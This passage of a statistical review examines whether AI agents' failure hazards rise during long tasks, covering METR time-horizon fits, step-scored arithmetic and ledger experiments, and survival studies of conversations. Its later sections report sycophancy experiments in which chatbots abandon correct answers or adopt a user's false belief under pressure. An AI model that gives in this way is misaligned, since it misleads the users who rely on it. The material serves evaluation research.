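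| Only tasks with lengths measured on humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row addresses the possibility that runs may not be independent. Agents launched together may share a problem such as a server fault, which makes their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task and inflates the estimate of k. Zhao therefore compared runs from batches separated by at least an hour. In the newer release, only five frontier models had enough of these pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval for k was 1.1–3.4 with all pairs and 0.95–3.6 with pairs from different batches. The second interval includes 1, so it does not rule out a constant hazard.

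The last row casts more doubt on the conclusion that k is above 1. In Time Horizon 1.1, 29% of tasks lack a usable human timing, and without those tasks none of the ten frontier models had an interval entirely above 1. Across all models in the release, the median estimate of k was about 1.5 with every task included, 1.3 with only human-timed tasks, and 1.0 with only tasks with estimated times, though fewer models had enough data for the last figure. Part of the high value may therefore come from mixing the two kinds of task. Random error in human times would instead lower the estimate of k, and Zhao could not determine which explanation is right.

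None of Zhao's main analyses gave an interval for k entirely below 1, so the repeated runs don't support the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data, which estimated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged over models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual horizon. With a constant hazard it would be four times shorter, and under Zhao's model the observed ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6. *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), an anonymous paper on the same data, also found shapes above 1 after correcting for frailty.

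### Whether a long task starts like a short one

Even a precise estimate of k would describe the hazard within a run only if the first 56 minutes of an eight-hour task are as hard as a separate 56-minute task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's examples make this doubtful. There is no particular reason to expect the first hour of writing graphics-processor code to be as easy for an agent as writing a short script to convert data. METR also avoids long tasks that split easily into short ones. It would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a multi-hour task should be a coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system.

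If longer tasks are harder per minute from the start, the estimate of k will be too high. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but twice as high per minute in a two-hour task as in a one-hour task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks will then succeed on 0.9⁴ = 66% of two-hour tasks, because it faces twice the hazard for twice as many minutes. A hazard that rises in proportion to the time worked, at the same rate in every task, also gives 66%. Both cases produce k = 2, but the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works only in the second.

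Zhao proves that results recorded only at the end of tasks can't separate these explanations, regardless of the number of runs or the statistical method. If longer versions of a task have lower success rates, an analyst can always draw a single declining survival curve through those rates and treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one. The data can contradict this prefix assumption in special cases, such as when a longer task has a higher success rate than a shorter one. Harder beginnings in long tasks usually don't contradict it, because they only make the curve steeper.

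Zhao found that the assumption failed in experiments on chains of arithmetic steps, where models made more errors on the same early steps when those steps belonged to a longer task. Nobody has run the equivalent test on METR's tasks. Evaluators could run it by building tasks of different lengths that begin the same way and checking whether each run is still correct at a fixed point. For now, METR's results are compatible with a hazard that rises within a run, but also with a constant or falling one if long tasks are harder from the outset.

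### Comparing models

The dispute is about the baseline, but Hamilton's fits also compare many models on the same tasks. κ showed no clear relation to a model's capability, while stronger models had a much lower hazard overall. Ord describes κ as clustering around 0.6 and attributes the progress in time horizons to the scale parameter, which reduces the hazard by the same proportion at all times. This means the hazards are proportional, with the choice of model as the risk factor. Hamilton obscures this point by arguing against a constant hazard because hazards in other fields are "not at all proportional". The hazards in Hamilton's curves change over time, but they are proportional between models with the same κ.

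Suppose a weaker model has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes and a stronger one has a horizon of two hours. If both follow Weibull curves with κ = 0.6, the weaker model's hazard is 4^0.6 ≈ 2.3 times the stronger model's at every human minute. But if one model has a κ of 0.6 and the other 0.9, as Hamilton's range for leading models allows, the ratio changes more than sixfold between the first minute and the eighth hour. The estimates for individual models are noisy, so this range does not show that κ differs between them.

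METR found some support for a common shape. When it fitted logistic curves with one slope for all models instead of a separate slope for each, predictions on held-out tasks improved, and Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed this. With log-logistic curves, however, the hazard ratio moves toward 1 even if the slope is the same, as noted earlier. For the same two models:

| Human minutes into the task | Hazard ratio, Weibull with κ = 0.6 | Hazard ratio, log-logistic with b = 0.8 |
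|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 120 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 480 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The stronger model keeps its full advantage throughout the task under the Weibull curves, but loses most of it by the eighth hour under the log-logistic curves. Both kinds of curve fit METR's data about equally well, so the data can't show whether the pooled hazard ratio between models is constant.

The shrinking ratios in the last column are exactly what the shrinking-ratio formula from the previous section gives for a constant true ratio of 3.0 and a frailty variance of 1, so they don't imply that the stronger model's advantage fades within any task. Other true ratios are also possible. If the same tasks are hard for both models and the stronger one lasts four times as long on each, the hazard ratio within a task is 4^k, which is 4 if k = 1 and 16 if k = 2. Both values are compatible with the same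 two curves. The assumption about shared difficulty is roughly right for METR's tasks, since Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' successes on the tasks.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to errors in the clock than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the best horizon, which depends on comparing models, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This agrees with the earlier point that proportional hazards stay proportional when the clock changes in the same way for all runs, although κ can change.

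The choice of model is also an unusual risk factor, because it affects everything an agent does. The effect of a faulty tool or a misleading instruction could change quite differently over time. Kwa and colleagues did study one feature of the tasks themselves, "messiness", which includes limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues also found that progress from one model to the next was similar on messier and less messy tasks, but this does not show whether messiness hurts performance more on longer tasks.

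A developer could run a suite like METR's with and without a faulty tool and compare the two curves. If the tool lowered success on long tasks more than a constant hazard ratio predicts, that would be a useful warning about long deployments. But it wouldn't show that the tool becomes more harmful as a run goes on, because long tasks may rely on the tool more heavily from the start. To distinguish the two explanations, the developer would have to record when each run fails.

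## Experiments that score each step of a task

When a program can check every step of a task, an evaluator can measure the hazard directly instead of inferring it from final results. Researchers have built several artificial tasks that allow this. Most of the models they tested are small or more than a year old, but the experiments can show things that benchmark curves can't, including whether a factor's effect changes during a run.

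### Making the task longer

Zhao gave language models chains of arithmetic. Each prompt contained a starting number and two lists, and the model computed each new number from the previous one and the next entry in each list, using xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ. Every value was between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic didn't get harder along the chain. A 24-step task was the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so Zhao could treat task length as a risk factor, fixed at the start of a run, and compare the same steps at both lengths.

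Each of the four preregistered experiments used 100 new chains, and the model attempted each chain eight times per length. Doubling the length made both models worse at the steps the two tasks share:

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Fall in the share of runs with all shared steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| S1, more random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
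| S1, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| S2 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| G | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

The effect of task length depended heavily on the step. In S1 at the recommended settings, success on the first 6 steps was almost the same in the 24-step and 48-step tasks (0.3 points higher in the 48-step task). By step 18, the 48-step task was 2 points behind. Of the runs that were still correct after step 18, 13.4% failed on steps 19–24 in the 48-step task, compared with 1.8% in the 24-step task, a ratio of about 7.

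Selection can't explain this growth. By step 18 the longer task had lost only 16 more runs out of 800 than the shorter one, and losing the harder chains early would have lowered its later failure rate. The exact ratio is less certain, because it is based on 14 failures in the short task. In S2, which used different chains, the short task's failure rate on the same steps was 5.4%. Dividing the longer task's 13.4% by that rate would give a ratio of only 2.5.

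Another possible explanation is that steps 19–24 come at the end of the short lists but in the middle of the long ones, and the end of a list may be easy to find. Failure would then depend on a step's distance from the end of the list. But this does not seem to explain everything, because gpt-oss-20b also failed more often in the longer task on steps 25–30, which are well before the end of either list. It failed 7.2% of the time on those steps in the 96-step task and 1.6% in the 48-step task.

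Zhao also separated the length of the lists from the number of answers requested, by giving the model long lists but telling it to output only the first half of the values. Each row below shows how many percentage points of success on the shared steps one change cost, with 95% intervals where Zhao reports them:

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 (7.9 to 15.1) | 16.9 (12.8 to 21.0) |
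| Requesting twice as many answers, which also drops the instruction to stop early | 1.3 (−3.5 to 5.8) | 11.4 (6.4 to 16.5) |
| Adding the instruction to stop early | −3.3 | 3.3 |

The lists contributed the most for both models, even though doubling them added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. That model's output also became 42% longer, so the cause could be harder lookups or longer reasoning. Requesting more answers clearly hurt only gpt-oss-20b. Some of that harm came from 69 of the 800 runs at length 96 that gave no readable answer, but it was still at least 2.7 points when Zhao counted all of those runs as correct on the shared steps.

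A short test can therefore underestimate the risk of failure even on the steps it covers. If an agent receives a larger assignment in deployment, with more material in its prompt, its hazard at step 20 may be higher than in the test. But the effect doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to length. In S1, going from 24 to 36 steps lowered performance on the shared steps by 9.4 points, and going from 36 to 48 lowered it by another 3.4.

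The choice between ratios and differences also affected one of Zhao's main comparisons, which tested Qwen3-8B on chains and on sets of unconnected sums. Doubling the length lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the unconnected sums and 9.5 on the chains, so length seemed to do more harm when each step depended on the last. On the log-odds scale, the drop was larger for the unconnected sums, because the model had got 99.9% of the short sets right and a small drop from there is a large change in odds. Zhao called the comparison inconclusive.

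The baseline hazard rose within the long runs too, at least on some chains. If a chain's hazard never rises, the probability of getting all 48 steps right must be at least the square of the probability of getting the first 24 right. In Pilot A, success on all 48 steps was 49.5 points below that minimum. This check compares two points in the same runs, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption that weakened the time-horizon analyses. Zhao also fitted the S1 results as if only each task's final outcome were known, with a correction for frailty. The estimated Weibull shape was 7.45, compared with 4.20 when the same method used steps within runs. The method tended to overestimate in simulations, but the gap is in the direction expected if long tasks are harder from early on.

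All of these results come from two open models and one kind of puzzle. The models used no tools, and each run was a single stretch of reasoning followed by a list of values. Zhao kept dated preregistration documents but did not deposit them with an outside registry.

### Falling accuracy and rising hazards

In a larger study covering a wider range of tasks, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) claims that the hazard rises during a run. Mittal analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, apply edits to a short string, and use a tool to trace a hidden chain of links. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third.

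Those averages include steps after a run's first error. Mittal reports that models rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall during a run even if the hazard didn't rise. Suppose that tasks have 30 steps, 37.5% of runs make an error at step 1, the rest have a constant hazard of 1.4%, and no run recovers. Average accuracy is then 0.58 over the first ten steps and 0.44 over the last ten, as Mittal found, even though the pooled hazard falls from 37.5% at step 1 to 1.4% afterwards. To estimate the hazard, Mittal would have to remove each run from the count after its first error.

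The link-tracing task gives some independent support for a rising hazard. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of 8-link chains but only 13% of 16-link chains, where a constant hazard would predict 76%. The gap is large even if each figure comes from only about 15 runs, as the published percentages suggest. But it compares tasks of different lengths, and Zhao's results show why the first eight links of a longer chain may not be as easy as an 8-link chain. Other results fit no survival curve, such as Qwen2.5-7B's success rising from 7% with four links to 33% with sixteen.

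Mittal's forecasts for real benchmarks have a different problem. They start from an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a law under which success on an H-step task is 0.61 to the power H. For eight steps that gives 0.02, but Mittal reports 0.42. Averaging over unlike combinations of model and task could produce the higher number, because the average of many eighth powers can be much larger than the eighth power of the average. One mixture that reproduces all five of Mittal's forecasts, from 0.42 at 8 steps to 0.24 at 100, is:

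| Share of model–task combinations | Reliability per step |
|---|---|
| 24% | 1 |
| 17% | 0.965 |
| 20% | 0.85 |
| 39% | 0.09 |

This is an extreme spread. On the link-tracing task, eight of the nine models had a per-link reliability above 0.5, judging by their success on four links, so about half of the combinations in the other three tasks would need a reliability close to zero. Mittal doesn't explain how the forecasts were calculated. If they are averages of this kind, the 0.24 for 100-step work mostly reflects the share of combinations that almost never fail, and gives little information about any particular agent.

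Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, also propose an error rate that rises linearly with puzzle depth. GPT-4o solved 78% of their permutation puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, where a constant hazard would predict 47%. They acknowledge that they fitted the error rate to overall accuracy at each depth instead of measuring it on correct histories, so deeper puzzles could again be harder from the start. The same caution applies to results for current models, which also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of building working 3D worlds in code, GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks at 13 steps was about a fifth of its short-task level. The same model running inside OpenAI's Codex tool declined the least.

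A smaller experiment measures hazards step by step and shows why a rise can be misleading. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a 400-step ledger with its reasoning mode off. At each step, the model received a record and had to number it, add two integers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Across 20 runs, the hazard of a mistake about repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

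Part of that rise came from a time-varying factor, the number of steps since a code first appeared. Repeats from 150 or 300 steps back can occur only late in a run, and the model often missed them. It did not get worse at repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The other late errors were false alarms about new codes, which rose from 1 in about 3,900 to 39 in about 3,700. That increase might be due to the number of codes in memory, the length of the context or time itself, since all three grow together.

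### Errors in the context

Some researchers think that long runs deteriorate because models imitate their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task even simpler than Zhao's. The model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

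Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured whether the model updated its total correctly at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even when that total was wrong. This avoids the problem with Mittal's averages, because one early error doesn't automatically make all later turns wrong. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with over 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy dropped in the large models too. They call this effect *self-conditioning*.

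Because the researchers chose the errors, the history must have caused the drop. Observational evidence is weaker. Guo and colleagues found that errors tend to follow errors in their puzzles, but a hard puzzle would cause both the earlier and later errors. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark.

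If an analyst counts the first error as the failure, self-conditioning can't affect the hazard, because every run still in the count has an error-free history. Serval used this as a check by stopping the count at a run's first mistake of any kind. The hazard of mistakes about repeated codes still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The size of the rise is uncertain because there were so few errors, but copied mistakes can't have caused it.

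Self-conditioning matters when small slips are tolerable and the failure being studied is more serious. Suppose an agent makes one slip per 100 steps, or three per 100 with a faulty tool, and the hazard of a serious failure is 0.001 × (1 + the number of slips so far). Leaving selection aside, the tool's hazard ratio for serious failure is 1.0 at the first step, 1.7 at step 50 and 2.7 at step 500. The tool always triples the rate of slips, and each slip always adds the same risk, but the tool's effect on serious failures grows as slips accumulate, and a 50-step test would miss most of this growth.

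The harm per error may not be constant either. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models that had just seen a tool call fail became more likely to make the same call again. Compared with one failure, two failures multiplied the probability of repeating the call by about 28, and three multiplied it by about 56, so most of the proportional increase came with the second failure. Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed nearly the whole effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise found that models became more susceptible to mistakes in their context as the number of mistakes grew.

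When Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing a pattern. Another is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so they worked out each turn afresh. Earlier errors still lowered the later accuracy of ordinary models that were asked to reason step by step.

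Later work suggests that this immunity depends on the task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check those solutions before answering. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, including one wrong solution in the context lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 52% to 18% and Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 41%. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

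The strongest models in that study lost much less accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy changed by between +1 and −6 points across four sets of competition problems, and Gemini 3 Pro's by between 0 and −4. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so these changes are uncertain. The wrong text was also an attempt at the same problem, whereas in Sinha and colleagues' experiment it was an answer to an earlier one. The study shows that errors in the context can still lower a thinking model's accuracy, but not whether frontier models get worse over hundreds of turns as errors accumulate.

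*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a more optimistic case, in which a model carried out the MD5 hashing algorithm through 196 dependent tool calls. To make the arithmetic reliable, the model did each basic operation several times and compared the answers. Errors therefore don't inevitably compound, at least in a system built to catch them early.

### Cutting the context

If old errors do harm, removing old text should help. Sinha and colleagues found that a mid-sized model, Gemma3 12B, sustained the task for longer when it was shown only its most recent turns, and that showing it fewer turns worked better.

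Mittal found the opposite. On the three tasks other than link-tracing, models received the same operations in one of three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a carried-over state, or all at once in a single prompt. Each time the task doubled in length, the log odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened history. Between 2 and 32 steps, the odds of success with the shortened history therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 relative to those with the full history.

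On the odds scale, the harm from cutting the context grew with task length. But these are odds of completing a whole task, and a constant hazard ratio can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 70% of full-history runs succeed at 2 steps. With a slope of −0.44, 29% would succeed at 32 steps. If the shortened history multiplied the hazard by 2.5 at every step, the success rates would be 41% and 4%, a slope of −0.68. Mittal's result is good evidence that cutting the context did harm on these tasks, but it gives little reason to think that the hazard ratio changed.

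The single-prompt version's success rate started lower than the full-history version's but had almost the same slope, −0.40. Its disadvantage was roughly constant on the odds scale, which would mean that its hazard ratio shrank as tasks got longer.

The two studies probably reached conflicting results because they removed different information. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so older turns can only mislead it. Mittal's tasks require several balances or a variable announced much earlier, and shortening the context also removed the models' own working. Mittal infers that the decline is caused by the number of steps rather than the length of the context, but the experiment changed the context's content as well as its length. *LEAD* (2026) compared plain truncation with splitting a problem into isolated steps, and found that the isolation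 was the main source of reliability. A shorter context seems to protect or harm an agent depending on whether the agent still has the information it needs.

### Restarting from a correct state

Restarting a model partway through a task can test whether the late steps are hard in themselves. When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B from the true value at step 24 (see the section on selection), its failure rate on steps 25–48 was only 1.4% to 4.6% for each block of six steps. The high failure rate late in the 48-step runs therefore came from the longer task, through its longer lists, the model's own earlier reasoning, or both.

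Serval's experiments corrected the state but left the history in place. At about step 100, Serval changed the record number in the model's previous answer to one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message, which made 15 of 20 runs lose count within 200 steps. No run lost count without that text. Repeated reminders prevented all of these errors, while neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder, given just after the model's first mistake, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that made a mistake, 8 then counted correctly for at least five steps, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. A developer who tested the single reminder for only a few steps would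 overestimate its protection over a long run.

Both experiments relied on a source that always supplied the correct value. Real agents rarely have one, and even a perfect restoration may not be enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model closely read 95 failed runs and judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

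### What the designs isolate

| Experiment | What the researcher changed | What counted as failure | What it can show about an effect over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, task length | Length of the whole task, with the early steps identical | First wrong step | Whether the hazard ratio differs between early and late steps |
| Mittal, context | How much history the model saw | Wrong final result | How the odds of success differ between short and long tasks |
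| Sinha and colleagues, rewritten history | Share of earlier answers that were wrong | Wrong update at turn 100 | How much a given level of error hurts at that point |
| Serval, irrelevant text | Text before every message | First error of each kind | Which abilities the text damages; no ratio for counting, which never failed without the text |

Of these experiments, only Zhao's directly shows a large change in a factor's effect within a run while the factor's level stays fixed. But its factor, task length, is unusual because it alters the prompt from the first token, whereas a faulty tool or a misleading message can arrive at any time. None of the four designs includes the test proposed in the section on statistical methods, which introduces the same brief exposure at different steps. Sinha and colleagues' method could do this with a small change. A researcher could insert the same five wrong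 answers just before turn 10, turn 100 or turn 400 of otherwise correct histories, and compare the next ten turns with those after an unaltered history of the same length.

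## Survival studies of conversations and repeated decisions

Several research groups have recorded the turn at which a chatbot or agent first gives in to pressure or temptation, so an analyst can compare a factor's effect early and late in a run. In this section, only Li and colleagues report a formal test of proportional hazards, but several other studies give figures that allow the comparison.

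### A proportionality test on chatbots

Li and colleagues put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They challenged each correct answer up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?", insulting the model, or claiming that most people disagree. A run failed when the model first changed its answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

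Besides prompt-to-prompt drift, the change in meaning from one user prompt to the next, the analysis used two related measures. Context-to-prompt drift compares the new prompt with the whole conversation so far, and cumulative drift adds up all the prompt-to-prompt jumps. One Cox model included these with other factors, and a larger one let the effect of drift differ between chatbots. The Schoenfeld tests gave these p-values:

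| Factor | Basic model | Model with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-prompt drift | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Context-to-prompt drift | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Cumulative drift | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Prompt length | 0.234 | 0.187 |
| Repetition | 0.421 | 0.356 |
| Interactions between chatbot and drift | not included | 0.003 |

The low p-values for prompt-to-prompt drift suggest that its effect changes over the conversation, but they don't show on which turns drift does the most harm or how much the effect changes. Li and colleagues don't report separate hazard ratios for early and late turns, and in a dataset this large even a small change could produce a p-value of 0.03.

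The evidence for any change is also modest. If all six effects in the larger model were constant and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time. Only the interactions meet the stricter threshold of 0.008, which is 0.05 divided by six. Their p-value of 0.003 summarizes tests on many terms (the larger model has 32 more than the basic one), and the paper doesn't explain how. If 0.003 is the smallest of 32 p-values, a result that low would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

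The structure of the data could also have caused false alarms. Up to nine runs share each question, but the standard errors account only for correlation within a run. The drift measures are related by construction, and in Metzger's simulations, described earlier, one version of the test rejected far too often when factors were correlated.

Even a real departure from proportionality might not come from drift itself. The challenges follow eight fixed templates, so the amount of drift between turns depends mostly on which template follows which. If some templates tend to appear late, the same amount of drift will correspond to different challenges on different turns, and its measured effect will change even if each challenge is always equally persuasive.

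### What the cross-check answers

Because prompt-to-prompt drift failed the test, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with accelerated failure time models. The effects had the same direction in both analyses. For GPT-4o, prompt-to-prompt drift had a hazard ratio of about 4.7 in the Cox model and cut survival time to about 15% of its length in the accelerated failure time model. Cumulative drift appeared protective in both analyses, multiplying survival time by 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the chatbot.

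This check tests whether the average direction of an effect depends on the statistical model. It can't show whether the effect changes between turns, because each factor still has a single estimate for the whole conversation. The version that predicted best was a Weibull model, the only family in which a constant acceleration factor implies a constant hazard ratio. It therefore also assumes proportional hazards, so its better predictions are not evidence against that assumption.

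The finding that cumulative drift protects chatbots may be partly an arithmetic effect. The accelerated failure time models use summary statistics for each conversation, and cumulative drift grows with every turn the chatbot survives. If every prompt differed from the last by 0.4 and drift had no effect on failure, a conversation that failed on turn 3 would have accumulated 0.8 of drift, and one that failed on turn 7 would have accumulated 2.4. Cumulative drift would then predict longer survival without causing it, which is a form of immortal time bias.

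The problem gets worse if the summaries also include the average jump, because the number of turns equals one plus the total drift divided by the average jump. A regression that includes both figures can therefore recover a conversation's length. A larger total will then go with longer survival and a larger average with shorter survival, which matches the directions Li and colleagues found. The Cox model avoids this by using only the drift up to each turn, although the runs that have survived the most drift may still be the sturdiest.

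The basic Cox model's prediction scores are another reason for caution. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.305 at turn 3 and 0.446 at turn 8. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every conversation. Changing hazard ratios are unlikely to explain such poor scores, because a Cox model's flexible baseline should still match the average failure rate on each turn. An error in calculating predictions from the fitted model is more likely.

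By contrast, the log-normal accelerated failure time model scored 0.000 at turn 8. A real forecast based on drift and question difficulty could hardly be that accurate, so either information about conversation length leaked into the model or the scoring treated censored conversations as failures.

Li and colleagues also describe the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as "high-risk", with a median survival of 4.2 turns, which contradicts the claim that cumulative drift is protective. This may be a wording error. Their table gives the high-risk group different survival times under each statistical model, which would make sense if they had grouped conversations by predicted risk instead.

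### Stronger pressure over 25 turns

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed current models for longer than the earlier work. One language model played a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and each run ended when an automated judge decided that the model being tested had asserted the user's false belief as its own. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on turn 12.

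Tang and colleagues varied the user's strength while keeping the target, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 100 questions the same. The standard user was Claude Sonnet 5 with a menu of 24 tactics, such as appeals to emotion or authority. One variation replaced it with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and another kept Sonnet 5 but allowed it only four tactics. The published failure rates imply the following average hazards, if 8% of conversations fail on turn 1 in every version, as they did in the main experiment:

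| Simulated user | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 25 | Hazard per turn, turns 2–5 | Hazard per turn, turns 6–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 92% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| Weaker model | 46% | 75% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Four tactics only | 33% | 81% | 7.6% | 6.1% |

The hazard ratio of the standard user to the weaker user model rises from 1.1 in the early turns to 2.3 later. An evaluator who stopped at turn 5 would conclude that the user's ability hardly affects failure. Applying the early ratio to the later turns would predict that 89% of conversations with the weaker user fail by turn 25, compared with the actual 75%. The size of the increase is uncertain (95% interval about 1.1-fold to 4.1-fold, if the conversations are independent), but this is one of the few direct comparisons of early and late effects in current models.

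The ratio between the standard user and the one with restricted tactics instead starts at 1.9 and falls to 1.4, although a drop of this size could easily be due to chance. A five-turn test would therefore have ranked the two changes in the wrong order, making the choice of tactics seem much more important than the user's ability.

The growing ratio may not reflect a time-varying effect. The instructions required a new argument on every turn, and Haiku 4.5 may have run out of good ones sooner. In that case the level of pressure changed, and equally good arguments might have had the same effect on turn 20 as on turn 3. Tang and colleagues could check this by having people rate the arguments without knowing which turn each came from.

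Selection is another possible explanation. DeepSeek may give in on some questions no matter who is pushing, while only a skilled user can persuade it on others. After DeepSeek has given in on the first group, the user's skill matters more among the remaining questions, even if its effect on each question is constant. This differs from the usual kind of selection, where some questions are harder for both users and the ratio normally shrinks toward 1. Repeating each question many times with both users would separate these cases.

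A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns. The judge's errors would probably make the hazard ratios too small. If it wrongly recorded failures at the same rate for every user, it would add the same amount to each hazard and pull the ratios toward 1.

### A protective instruction over five replies

*FIGS* (2026), another test of sycophancy, offers better evidence for a constant effect. It compared a baseline system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation, with two prompts called "factual" and "optimal". Both prompts made failures less common over five user turns. They had little effect on when the remaining failures occurred:

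| System prompt | Failures cited | Share in replies 1–3 | Share in replies 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | About 1,400 | 43% | 57% |
| Factual | About 270 | 37% | 63% |
| Optimal | About 300 | 43% | 57% |

The optimal prompt protected equally well early and late. The 90% interval for the change in its effect, about 0.8 to 1.2, lies within the 1.5-fold limits used earlier to illustrate an equivalence test. The factual prompt's protection may have weakened slightly, since its ratio of late to early failures was about 1.3 times the baseline ratio (95% interval 1.0 to 1.7).

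These are ratios of failure counts, and they would differ from hazard ratios if many conversations had already failed by the later replies. Failures in related conversations are also unlikely to be independent, so the intervals should be wider. Still, the result shows that a factor's effect can stay about the same while the baseline rises. Only 6% of sycophancy failures were in the first reply. But five replies are too few to show whether an instruction still works after hundreds of replies.

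### Personas in the marshmallow experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues recorded far more failures, 14,025 in 84,540 runs of the marshmallow task. Their regression gives a constant odds ratio of 8.65 for playing a child instead of an adult, 5.60 for playing a senior, and 1.10 for having to question oneself before each decision.

A single odds ratio mostly reflects a risk factor's effect at the steps where most failures occur. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, report 19,200 runs of the same task on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. Of the agents, 24.1% gave in, more than half of them at the first step. The odds ratio of 66.3 for a child persona therefore depends at least as much on the first step as on the other 19 combined.

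An analyst could test whether the persona's effect changes by adding the factor-by-step term γ x g(t) from the section on statistical methods. Here x indicates a child persona, and g(t) is 0 at the first step and 1 afterwards. The persona's odds ratio at later steps is then exp(γ) times its odds ratio at the first step, so γ is zero if the effect is constant. Splitting the later steps at step 14 would show whether the persona matters more or less near the end.

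The analyst should fit this term separately for each model. The child persona's odds ratio is 66.3 for Gemini but 8.65 in the pooled data. Gemini also fails mostly at the start of the run, while some other models fail more often late. Pooling all eight models could therefore make the persona's effect appear to fade even if it were constant within every model.

The published results that suggest persona effects fade can each be explained another way. Bogdanov and colleagues note that child and craving personas amplify the early spike in some models, but a constant odds ratio would do that too. If an adult persona's hazard is 1% at the first step and 0.1% later, an odds ratio of 8.65 raises these to 8.0% and 0.9%, which makes the spike much taller.

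In a separate comparison, removing the persona instructions suppressed the early spike and flattened the hazard. This suggests that personas raise the risk of failure mostly at the start. But the runs with personas combine many roles, and if some roles make nearly every agent give in immediately, only agents with calmer roles remain after step 1. Comparing steps within each role would show whether its effect declines.

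The reasons agents gave for taking the marshmallow also changed. In the first six steps, agents cited impulse or craving in 42.6% of failures. In the last six, that share fell to 16.0%, while agents cited fatigue in 19.7% of failures and weighed costs against benefits in 42.4%. If a child persona causes failures mainly by making agents impulsive, its effect might weaken as impulsive failures become rarer.

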